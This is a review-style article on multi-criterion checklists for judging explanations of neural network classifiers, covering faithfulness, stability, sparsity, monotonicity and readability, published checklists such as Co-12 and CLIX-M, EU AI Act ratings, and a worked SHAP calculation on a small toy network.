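# Multi-criterion checklists for assessing the interpretability of neural network classifiers

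## Neural classifiers, explanations and the terms used to judge them

An interpretability checklist is a set of tests for explanations of a machine-learning model's decisions. The tests cover several criteria, usually faithfulness, stability, sparsity, monotonicity and human readability. Developers use them to find faults in a model, and auditors use them to check whether the stated reason for a decision was the real one. They are most needed for neural classifiers, which are neural networks that sort inputs such as X-rays, loan applications or scanned documents into categories.

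### What a neural classifier computes

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a non-linear function to them and passes the results on. A classifier outputs one number per category, which can be a raw value on an open-ended scale, called a logit, or a probability that a final formula computes from the logits. Either can serve as the classifier score, written f(x), which is the number the network gives to the class being explained. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, add the conventions that a higher score must mean stronger support for the output and that the class stays fixed when the tester changes the input.

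Here is a network small enough to check by hand, with four inputs:

f(x) = 3·x1 + 2·max(0, x2 + x3 − 1) + 0·x4

For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the score is 5. The non-linear part is max(0, …), which is zero unless x2 and x3 together exceed 1.

The importance of x2 depends on the rest of the input. Switching x2 from 1 to 0 lowers the score by 2 when x3 is 1 but does not change it when x3 is 0. The weights are the same in both cases, so no weight or product of weights can be read as the importance of x2.

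A person can work all this out with four inputs, but networks are often much larger. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays that had 6,963,081 parameters, and they wrote that numbers of that size make it difficult to identify which variables drive a prediction. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, emphasizes depth. Stacking many non-linear functions is a large part of why networks perform well, but it also makes them hard to explain. The full chain of functions would be a perfectly accurate explanation but, as Camburu remarks, of no use to a human.

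### Attributions and baselines

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation as a presentation of aspects of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms humans can understand. The most common type in the papers they reviewed rates the input features by importance. An attribution is an explanation of this type that gives each feature a number for its contribution to the classifier's score. For an image, software usually draws these numbers as a heatmap.

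"x1 contributed 3" means little until someone says compared with what. The baseline settles this. It is the value, or set of values, that stands in for a feature treated as absent: an all-black image, for instance, or a vector of zeros in place of a word. Many methods then require the attributions w1 to wn to add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline b:

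w1 + … + wn = f(x) − f(b)

In the small network, the score rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0, 0) to 5, which leaves 5 points to divide among the inputs. SHAP, a family of methods based on a game-theory rule for dividing a total among contributors, assigns them as (3, 1, 1, 0), referred to here as explanation A. If the 5 is a logit in a two-class network, the probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.993, so an attribution of the probability divides only 0.493. Checking an attribution therefore requires knowing which score and baseline it used.

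The choice of baseline can also distort the measurement. If part of a document is replaced with blanks, the network receives input unlike anything in its training data, so the score may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with neural networks that process a page's text, layout and image together. They tried several baselines for each type of input, replaced between 10% and 80% of the features at random, and kept the baselines that reduced the network's performance least. They reasoned that every baseline removes information, so any extra drop in performance more likely comes from the unfamiliar input. This is a rule of thumb, but it makes the choice of baseline explicit.

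### One prediction or the whole model, added afterwards or built in

A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns the whole model. *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives explaining why a particular loan application was rejected as an example of the first, and identifying the key features that govern galaxy formation as an example of the second. Using a global explanation for a single case is risky because such explanations usually replace the network with a simpler model that imitates it. Camburu points out that a simple model can hardly reproduce every irregularity of a highly non-linear one, so a global explanation of the loan model may be wrong for a particular applicant.

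A separate question is whether the explanation comes from outside the model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, drew the distinction between transparency, which is about how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily exposing its mechanism. Heatmaps, generated sentences and "this tumour resembles these earlier ones" are all post-hoc. Transparency comes in three kinds:

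- Simulatability: a person can step through the entire calculation in reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it settles on a unique solution.

Lipton argued that linear models and decision trees are not always more transparent than neural networks. A linear model with thousands of features, or a very deep tree, can be harder to follow than a compact network. Linear weights can also mislead. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system. The four-input network above is a good test case because it is simulatable, so one can compare an explanation of it with the known calculation. This is impossible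 with seven million parameters.

Some networks have built-in explanations. Camburu describes a design in which one module selects a few words and a second module predicts from those words alone. Researchers have also treated attention weights, the proportions in which a network layer mixes information from its input positions, as a built-in explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking with the same tests as any post-hoc method, and they cite several papers from 2019 that cast doubt on attention as an explanation.

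### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that their field largely judged whether an explanation was good by the standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with experts doing the real task. For example, doctors use the explanation while making diagnoses, and the experimenter measures whether they catch more errors, ideally compared with doctors using an explanation written by a human. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. A program computes a formal property, such as how few features the explanation uses,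 as a proxy for quality.

Computed proxies are easy to run, and most of the tests on a checklist are of this kind. But Doshi-Velez and Kim considered a proxy most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated it. Most work since then has gone ahead without that validation. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning hand-picked examples that look right, and one in five tested with users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader search, which found human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%.

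The figures of one in five and 0.7% differ mostly because the two teams counted different things. Nauta and colleagues read papers that proposed a method. Suh and colleagues used every paper with explainability keywords as the denominator, but looked for human studies only among the 253 papers whose wording suggested human involvement, so 0.7% is probably an undercount. By either figure, most papers don't include tests with people.

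### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg asked researchers to stop confusing faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour, with plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what people think the right reasons are. With X-rays, for example, an explanation can have one property without the other.

Chest X-rays often carry a small marker identifying the patient's left or right side, and its style varies between sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 using positive images from one collection and negative images from another, as had been done for several published systems. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the markers.

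A doctor would call such a heatmap wrong, since a label in the corner is no basis for diagnosing an infection. But the heatmap may misrepresent the network, or the network may really use the marker, and the heatmap alone cannot show which. To find out, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, the other one lowered them, and the effect was significantly larger than that of swapping random patches of the same size. The heatmap had correctly shown that the classifier relied on the marker, which was a flaw in the classifier. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

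Two years earlier, Zech and colleagues showed why a network would learn to do this. In their data, 34.2% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, against 1.2% from another. Ranking patients' pneumonia risk by hospital alone scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained to identify the hospital system did so correctly for 99.95% of the images from the low-pneumonia system, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. These heatmaps do not prove that the pneumonia network used the token, because they come from a different network, so the marker swap is more direct evidence.

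The opposite error is more dangerous. If the method had drawn a neat heatmap over the lungs regardless of what the network was doing, the doctor would have approved and the flaw would have stayed hidden. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

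Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Success in a real task does not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it because they would learn that highlighted words signal a correct answer, even though those words had nothing to do with the model's decision. The top level of Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme therefore measures usefulness but not faithfulness, and a checklist needs an item for each.

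Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any explanation to be strictly faithful, because every explanation simplifies. They preferred to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

### The five criteria, and why one number has not sufficed

The usual checklist criteria are these:

- Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour.
- Stability is how little an explanation changes under small changes of input, repeated runs or retraining.
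- Sparsity is how far an explanation concentrates its weight on few features.
- Monotonicity is a name for several different tests of order, one of which checks whether the score moves steadily in one direction as the tester removes features in order of their attributions.
- Human readability is whether the intended users can understand an explanation and use it correctly, as shown by tests with people.

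Papers often use sparsity as a proxy for readability. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) describes complexity, the opposite of sparsity, as a common proxy for understandability.

A good result on one criterion does not guarantee a good result on the others. For example, a program could explain every decision of the four-input network with the same fixed weights, (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0), without using the network at all. This explanation, C, is perfectly stable because it never changes, and fairly sparse because 80% of its weight is on one feature. But it wrongly ranks x2 far above x1. At (1, 1, 1, 1), removing x1 lowers the network's output by 3 points, while removing x2 lowers it by 2.

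Real methods also do well on some metrics and badly on others. Saifullah and colleagues tested 13 explanation methods on four neural networks and eight document datasets, using 17 metrics, and only a few methods did consistently well. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, ranked first for stability but among the worst for sparsity. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, was among the best at making its attributions add up to the right total, but was far behind every other method on sparsity. An average over all 17 metrics would have hidden most of these differences. Occlusion, which covers part of the input and records how the score changes, did best overall.

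Faithfulness alone is a poor candidate for the single number, because different measures of it can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues took three established measures and showed that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. In the four-input network, which explanation is more faithful depends on which features are removed. Explanation A is (3, 1, 1, 0). Explanation B is the network's gradient, (3, 2, 2, 0), which is the rate at which the score responds to each input. When features are removed one at a time, B predicts every drop in the score exactly, while A is off by 1 for both x2 and x3. When all the features are removed together, A predicts the drop of 5 exactly, while B predicts 7.

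Shanklin and colleagues think that "accurately represents the model's behaviour" leaves open exactly what an attribution asserts, and that the intended use has to determine this. They therefore do not think that one of the measures must be the true one. Their example is American lending, where the law requires creditors to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. They found that this purpose can justify some choices of measure but does not settle others.

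Even a team that agreed on a measure would have to decide what score counts as a pass. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of 41 metrics for explanations, found that few of them have a clear threshold for a good explanation.

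## Choosing the items of a checklist

Researchers have proposed far more criteria for explanations than any assessor could test. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly), a report on a 2025 seminar, summarizes a talk in which Timo Speith counted nearly 250 proposed properties across 160 publications. Many of the names overlap, so there are fewer distinct properties, but the assessor still has to choose. The choice depends on who will use the explanation, what they will decide with it and what kind of data the network takes. A criterion belongs on the checklist if an explanation that fails it could lead that user to a worse decision.

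### Users, decisions and data

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a bank whose model recommends approving or refusing loans. A loan officer checking the recommendation to approve Alice may learn most from similar applicants the bank approved before. Bob, whose application the bank refused, wants to know why, and which few factors he could change. A bank executive cares less about individual applicants than about whether the model generally relies on sensible factors.

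An attribution for a single prediction suits only Bob. The executive needs a global explanation, for which the usual stability test is useless. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a global explanation is the same for every input, so a small change to the input cannot alter it.

The decision determines which mistakes are harmful. An explanation can list a feature that does not affect the score (a false positive) or leave out one that does (a false negative). Bob will act on the list, so a false positive could lead him to spend months on something that makes no difference. Subhash and colleagues contrast an applicant like him with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The scientist can use her own knowledge to discard false positives, but a false negative could make her miss a discovery. She can also spend longer on the explanation,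 so brevity matters less.

The type of data matters because most tests count or compare features, and a feature is not always a meaningful unit. Each field on a loan form has a meaning, but a single pixel of an X-ray has none by itself. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) note that explanations based on raw pixels are often noisy, and suggest larger units such as strokes or textures. An assessor working with images should therefore choose the unit before counting how many units an explanation uses.

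Related measurements can make explanation methods that agree appear to disagree. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) give the example of vital signs in their paper on explainable AI (XAI), *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*. One method may emphasize respiratory rate and another oxygen flow, although both point to the same breathing trouble. A test that compares only the names of the top features would count this as a disagreement.

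### A developer looking for a spurious feature

A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it, like the corner markers on the COVID-19 X-rays. Participants in the seminar worked out how a team might look for one. In their hypothetical example, a network sorts images of tumours into five types and confuses types 2 and 3. The team produces heatmaps for a set of validation images, and a medical expert reviews them and proposes corrections. The developers then retrain the network and test it on images that nobody has used before.

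For this purpose, Stumpf and colleagues prioritize the network's improved performance, the faithfulness and stability of the explanations, and whether the developers understand the explanations and can act on them. They consider end users' satisfaction less relevant. They also ask for a comparison between people who improve the network with explanations and people who do so without. Otherwise, evaluators could credit the explanations with improvements that a second look at the data would have produced anyway.

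Faithfulness should be a gate here, meaning a criterion that an explanation must pass before any other score counts. Suppose x4 in the four-input network from the previous section records the marker. Its coefficient is 0, and explanations A, B and C all correctly give it no weight. If the developers retrain the network on worse data and the coefficient rises to 4, SHAP and the gradient both give x4 a weight of 4, but C still gives it 0 because C does not depend on the network. C looked as good as the others on this point when the original network was used, so the checklist item has to test whether the explanation changes when the network starts to use the suspected feature.

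The remaining criteria need some adjustment. Plausibility should not earn points, because the developer is looking for implausible behavior. A strict limit on length is risky, since a list of three features omits a marker that ranks fourth. Some instability from image to image may be tolerable if the marker recurs across hundreds of images. Readability matters, but it should be tested on developers, for example by asking them what will happen to the score if someone swaps the marker.

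### A lender giving reasons for a refusal

A refused applicant usually sees one explanation, once, and cannot check it. This makes most of the criteria stricter and changes what the faithfulness item must test.

Suppose that the same network computes a refusal score, that x1, x2 and x3 are three facts that count against the applicant, and that the bank refuses anyone who scores 2.5 or more. An applicant who scores 5 wants to know whether correcting x2 and x3 would be enough to get the loan. According to explanation B, which is (3, 2, 2, 0), the score would fall to 1 and the bank would approve the loan. According to explanation A, which is (3, 1, 1, 0), it would fall to 3 and the bank would still refuse. The network's actual score with both facts corrected is 3, so B would mislead the applicant, even though it predicts exactly the effect of removing either feature alone. The developer, who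 suspects a single feature, could safely use B, but the lender needs a faithfulness test that removes the combinations of features an applicant might plausibly change.

Stability matters because two people with nearly identical files and the same decision should not receive different reasons. The lender should also check that running the software twice on one file gives the same list. Sparsity matters because the applicant wants only a few reasons. Readability needs to be tested with applicants, since the bank's data scientists do not represent them well. A lender may also want the refusal score to always rise with the number of missed payments. This requirement, called monotonicity, applies to the network and does not depend on the explanation.

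A useful item outside the usual five is homogeneity, Subhash and colleagues' term for whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people. A lender's stated reasons could be accurate for most applicants but poor for one ethnic group and still pass every item that is averaged over all applicants, so faithfulness should be reported separately for each group.

### Four published lists

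The earliest of the four lists comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who designed neural networks with built-in explanations. Their network computes its score as a sum over a few concepts:

f(x) = θ1(x)·h1(x) + … + θk(x)·hk(x)

Here h1 to hk measure how strongly each concept is present, and θ1 to θk are relevance weights that the network computes for each input. The concepts and their weights are the explanation. Training penalizes weights that change quickly between similar inputs.

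"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" first checks that the networks still predict well, then evaluates whether their explanations are explicit, faithful and stable. An explanation is explicit if people can understand it immediately, but the paper does not measure this. Its evidence is a set of pictures of handwritten digits with the concepts beside them, one of which "seems to be associated with diagonal strokes". To test faithfulness, it removes features, records how far the probability of the predicted class drops, and correlates the drops with the relevance weights. To test stability, it measures how much the explanation can change near each input, relative to the change in the input.

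In one demonstration, adding a little noise to an image of a digit changed the network's probability by no more than 0.0001 but visibly changed the explanations from established methods. The self-explaining networks gave by far the most stable explanations. They had been trained with a penalty for instability, so this result is stronger evidence that the penalty works than that the design is generally better. The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, at least on the digits, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at its strongest. Subhash and colleagues later noted that the stability measure also depends on the scale of a method's attributions, so multiplying every attribution by ten makes the method look ten times less stable.

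A year later Arya and colleagues released AI Explainability 360, open-source software from IBM with eight explanation methods and two metrics for attributions. The faithfulness metric sets one feature at a time to its baseline and checks whether features with larger attributions cause larger falls in the class probability. The monotonicity metric starts from the baseline, restores the features with positive attributions from least to most important, and checks whether the probability rises at every step. Arya and colleagues present both as proxies and describe human evaluation as the usual gold standard. Neither metric measures whether an explanation is stable, short or understandable. Quantus, a later open-source library, computes many more metrics, including some for stability and sparsity, but such software cannot test readability either.

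Nauta and colleagues took a broader approach and derived twelve properties from earlier writing on what makes a good explanation. All the names begin with "Co", hence Co-12. Six concern the content of the explanation:

- Correctness: it is true to the model.
- Completeness: it covers the model's behaviour.
- Consistency: identical inputs get identical explanations.
- Continuity: similar inputs get similar explanations.
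- Contrastivity: it shows why the model gave this output and not another.
- Covariate complexity: its features and their interactions are simple enough to understand.

Another three concern presentation: compactness (size), composition (format) and confidence (information about certainty). The last three concern the user: context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (agreement with prior knowledge) and controllability (whether the user can influence the explanation).

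Nauta and colleagues used the list to sort the evaluations in the 312 papers from the previous section. Of the one in five papers that tested with users, 23% recruited experts in the field, or roughly 16 papers. Of all 312, 58% contained some quantitative test, but most of these covered only one or two of the twelve properties. Seventy-three papers tested exactly one, often coherence, also called plausibility. A method could therefore be published with a quantitative result but no evidence that it was true to the model. They recommend choosing several tests that together cover as many of the properties as possible.

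CLIX-M, which Brankovic and colleagues published in June 2025, is the only one of the four that looks like an ordinary checklist. It has 14 items for developers and reviewers of medical systems, each with a note on where in a paper to report it. Clinicians rate three of the items on four-point scales: domain relevance (very irrelevant to very relevant), coherence (very incoherent to very coherent), and actionability (not actionable to highly actionable).

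Brankovic and colleagues warn against adding the three ratings together, except to get an overall impression of usability, because each measures something different. Their example of a long hospital stay shows the difficulty, since it signals a higher risk that the patient will deteriorate but a clinician can do nothing about it. If the answers were numbered from 1 to 4, a feature rated 4, 4 and 1 would have the same average as one rated 3 on all three. Brankovic and colleagues recommend keeping the answers as categories and asking several experts, since expert reasoning varies.

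They also advise showing clinicians only highly relevant, actionable variables on a dashboard, with others as optional context at most. This may well be sensible for a busy ward. But if length of stay drove the prediction and the dashboard omits it, the dashboard does not show why the network made that prediction, and an assessor should not score it as a faithful explanation.

Published uses of CLIX-M are at an early stage. Rotbei, Matías Soler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, applied it to models that predict low or high blood sugar in emergency patients at 11 Spanish hospitals. Their SHAP results are for gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees and is not a neural network. They describe a review by practising clinicians in words, without ratings on the four-point scales, and credit CLIX-M with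 a principle of "simulatability" that is not among its 14 items. They conclude that the clinicians' review and the medical literature confirm mechanisms rather than coincidence. One reason to doubt this is the warning in CLIX-M's item on causal validity that SHAP shows correlations and does not establish causes. The study suggests that a team can report compliance with a checklist without producing scores that others could check.

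The table sorts the items of the four lists under the five criteria.

| Criterion | Self-explaining networks (2018) | AI Explainability 360 (2019) | Co-12 (2022) | CLIX-M (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness | Faithfulness | Correctness, completeness | None |
| Stability | Stability | None | Consistency, continuity | Confidence, consistency, robustness |
| Sparsity | None; a small number of concepts is part of the design | None | Compactness | None |
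| Monotonicity | None; a monotone sum is part of the design | Monotonicity | None; an example under covariate complexity | None |
| Human readability | Explicitness, judged from examples | None | Covariate complexity, composition and context come closest | Domain relevance, reasonableness and actionability, as rated by clinicians |
| Other items | Prediction accuracy, checked first | None | Contrastivity, confidence, coherence, controllability | Purpose, correctness, causal validity, narrative reasoning, bias and fairness, model troubleshooting, interpretation, limitations |

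None of the lists covers all five. The most surprising gap is that CLIX-M omits faithfulness. A doctor using it would give the corner-marker heatmap a low rating, even though the heatmap accurately represented the classifier. Brankovic and colleagues say that the clinical items may not matter if the only aim is troubleshooting the model, but a developer who drops those items must still add a test of faithfulness.

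Existing checklists all assess readability weakly. Asking clinicians whether an explanation is coherent and useful is better than asking nobody, but it does not establish that they understood it. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both the understanding people report and the understanding they show on a test, because overconfident users may rely on a system too much.

### The same words for different tests

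"Correctness" is the most confusing term, because in Co-12 it means agreement with the model, while in CLIX-M it means agreement with the ground truth, such as the region of an image that experts have marked as diseased. The corner-marker heatmap is therefore correct under Co-12 and incorrect under CLIX-M. CLIX-M also calls its plausibility item "reasonableness" in the checklist itself and "coherence" in the accompanying text.

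The terms for stability are just as confusing. Subhash and colleagues found that the same property is called robustness in one paper, stability in another and fidelity in a third. "Consistency" in Co-12 is about identical inputs, while in CLIX-M it includes whether different explanation methods agree, although methods that agree can all be wrong. CLIX-M's "robustness" item only requires the team to describe how it combined several explanations, if it did so, and doesn't measure stability.

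"Sufficiency" has two meanings, and an explanation can meet one but not the other. For Stumpf and colleagues, a sufficient explanation is the smallest set of features that still produces the same outcome. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) uses the word for an explanation that leaves out only irrelevant features. In the lending example, x1 alone gives a refusal score of 3, above the threshold of 2.5. An explanation that names only x1 is therefore sufficient in the first sense, but not in the second, because x2 and x3 also raised the score.

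"Monotonicity" can refer to how the self-explaining network adds up its concepts, to the stepwise test in AI Explainability 360, or to a simple relationship between a feature and the output, as in Co-12. A network could satisfy any one of these without the others. A checklist item is therefore less likely to be misunderstood if it describes the procedure before naming the property, for example by starting with "We set each feature to zero and correlated the fall in the logit with its attribution."

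### Ratings of methods against the EU AI Act

A lender in the European Union might take its criteria from the EU's AI Act, which treats credit scoring as a high-risk use. Sovrano and colleagues identify three layers of explanation duties for high-risk systems. Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider to document how the system works. Articles 13 and 14 require instructions that help the organization using the system to interpret and oversee its output. Article 86 requires that organization to give affected people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

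Many of these duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the main deadline for high-risk systems of this type by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged. Raposo (2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*) likewise considers the amendments more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels has mainly gained time. Banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), gives 2028 as the expected year for the Act to take full effect. Article 86 gives a right to the person affected and is separate from the provider's duties, so a lender should check its date in the amended text rather than assume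 the same delay covers it.

In April 2026 Sovrano and colleagues rated ten explanation methods against these articles. They scored each method from 1 (property not exhibited) to 5 (fully exhibited) on seven properties: no false positives, no false negatives, completeness, stability, resistance to manipulation, sparsity and level of detail. ChatGPT proposed the first scores from the research literature, and the researchers reviewed and changed every one. They also judged which properties each article requires. For Article 86 they treated no false positives, no false negatives, stability and sparsity as mandatory, and gave resistance to manipulation half weight. The scheme omits monotonicity. It also omits readability, because they studied the methods that extract information and not the way a lender presents it.

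The final score for an article divides the ratings by 5, averages them within faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and then averages the three results. For Article 86 the two best methods were SHAP and Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules:

- SHAP: (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.80
- Anchors: (0.70 + 0.33 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.68

Anchors came second even though its stability rating was 1, the lowest possible, under an article for which stability was supposedly mandatory. Its perfect rating for sparsity compensated for this. The 1 also added to its score, because ratings are divided by 5 and "not exhibited" therefore counts as 0.2. The ranking held when the authors varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings, which are probably less reliable. They state that the scores do not prove compliance and that a rating has meaning only relative to the other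 methods in the set.

A more basic limit is that nobody trained a network for these ratings. Each rating is a judgement of a method in general, based on what other researchers have written, whereas a measurement concerns the explanations of one trained network with particular settings. The two can differ sharply. SHAP received 4 out of 5 for stability, on the grounds that its attributions are usually stable "for a fixed model and input". But the study defines stability as similar explanations for similar inputs, and when Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched nearby inputs, SHAP was one of the methods whose explanations changed most. SHAP received a 3 for sparsity, although KernelSHAP had come last by far in the measurements by Saifullah and colleagues.

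Settings alone can undo a high rating. SHAP scored 5 for avoiding false negatives, and with a baseline of (0, 0, 0, 0) it does give weight to every feature that matters in the four-input network. A lender might reasonably prefer to compare each applicant with a typical one, say (0, 1, 1, 0). The score at this baseline is 2, which leaves 3 points to explain, and SHAP gives all of them to x1:

(3, 0, 0, 0)

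The other two features receive an attribution of zero because the applicant's values for them match the baseline. Yet setting x2 to 0 would lower the score by 2. Ratings of methods help the assessor decide with little effort which ones to try. The assessor then has to compute explanations for the specific network, using the baseline that the lender will use, and test them.

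## Computing SHAP attributions for a neural classifier

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 game-theory rule for dividing a total. The rule is short, but it is hard to apply, mostly because one must decide what it means for a feature to be absent and estimate the result for a network with more than a few inputs.

### Sharing out the score

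*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the Shapley value using a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The employees arrive one at a time, and each one's share of the profit is how much it rises when she arrives, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

In a classifier, the features are the employees and the score is the profit. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present and the others take their baseline values. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

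φi = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The difference on the right is the change in value when i is added to S. The factorials give the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

The example network, f(x) = 3·x1 + 2·max(0, x2 + x3 − 1) + 0·x4, has four features, which can arrive in 24 orders. At (1, 1, 1, 1) with baseline (0, 0, 0, 0), x1 adds 3 points in every order and x4 never adds any. The remaining 2 points appear only when x2 and x3 are both present, so the later arrival brings in both points:

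| Order | x2 adds | x3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| x2 before x3 (12 orders) | 0 | 2 |
| x3 before x2 (12 orders) | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

This gives explanation A, (3, 1, 1, 0). The formula gives the same result. For x2, only the sets containing x3 contribute. Three of them have a weight of 1/12 each, and the set of all three other features has a weight of 1/4. These weights add up to 1/2, and half of 2 points is 1.

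An exact calculation needs the score for every possible set of features. With d features, there are 2^d sets, because each feature is either included or left out. That means 16 evaluations of the network for four features and more than a billion for 30.

### The rules behind the formula

The usual argument for Shapley values is that they are the only attributions that satisfy four rules, or axioms:

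- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the score gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the score and they have the same input and baseline values.
- Linearity: if the score is the sum of two functions, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for the two functions.

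Later tests compare A with two other explanations, B and C, each of which breaks at least one of these rules. B, the gradient (3, 2, 2, 0), breaks efficiency because it counts the interaction twice, once for x2 and once for x3. C, the fixed weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0), adds up to 1 and gives x2 and x3 different weights, although the network treats them alike.

Lundberg and Lee stated the result with three properties and argued that symmetry was unnecessary. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that always adding the features in one fixed order is a counterexample. In the example network, the order x1, x2, x3, x4 gives attributions of (3, 0, 2, 0). These have the correct sum and give x4 nothing, but x3 gets the whole interaction only because it was added later.

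Sundararajan and Najmi also pointed out that the uniqueness result applies only after someone has chosen v. The axioms do not determine which v to use, and different ways of removing features produce different v, and therefore different Shapley values for the same prediction.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's original paper, estimates the values by regression. It works on any model because it needs only the scores. The software draws a number of feature sets, replaces the absent features in each, and runs the network on the resulting inputs. It then looks for one number per feature such that

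v(S) ≈ v(∅) + the sum of φi over the features in S

where v(∅) is the score with every feature absent. The fit minimizes the squared errors, giving each set the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three features has a weight of 1/4 and a set of two has a weight of 1/8. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fit to match the baseline score and the actual score exactly.

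No such sum can match the example network on every set. For example, A predicts 1 point for x2 alone, but the network gives 0. Among attributions that add up to 5, A has the smallest weighted squared error, 1.5. Giving the whole interaction to x2, as in (3, 2, 0, 0), doubles the error to 3.

The regression returns the exact Shapley values when it uses all 2^d feature sets, but with a sample of them it returns an estimate that can differ from run to run. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for images of handwritten digits. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes computing SHAP values for a credit dataset with only ten features. They used up to all 1,024 feature sets and filled in the absent features from 100 real cases, so each explanation required scoring up to about 100,000 inputs. Explaining 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one data-centre GPU.

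Sampling methods differ in efficiency. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared several estimators with exact values, using boosted decision trees instead of neural networks because exact values can be computed quickly for trees. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled set of features with its complement did best with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, methods that take more samples for the features whose contributions vary most did better.

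### DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

Two faster methods use the network's internal computations. DeepSHAP, which extends the earlier method DeepLIFT, works backward through the layers, comparing each internal value at the input with its value at the baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) analyse its simplest rule, Rescale, in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*. At each non-linear unit, Rescale divides the change in output by the change in input and treats the unit as a straight line with that slope. The rule is exact for a single unit but approximate for the network as a whole. DeepSHAP needs roughly one backward pass per baseline, and its attributions always sum to the difference between the network's output at the input and its average output over the baselines.

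In the example network, x2 + x3 − 1 rises from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input, while the non-linear part of the score rises from 0 to 2, so the slope is 2/2 = 1. Both x2 and x3 rose by 1, so each gets 1 point, and DeepSHAP's result matches A.

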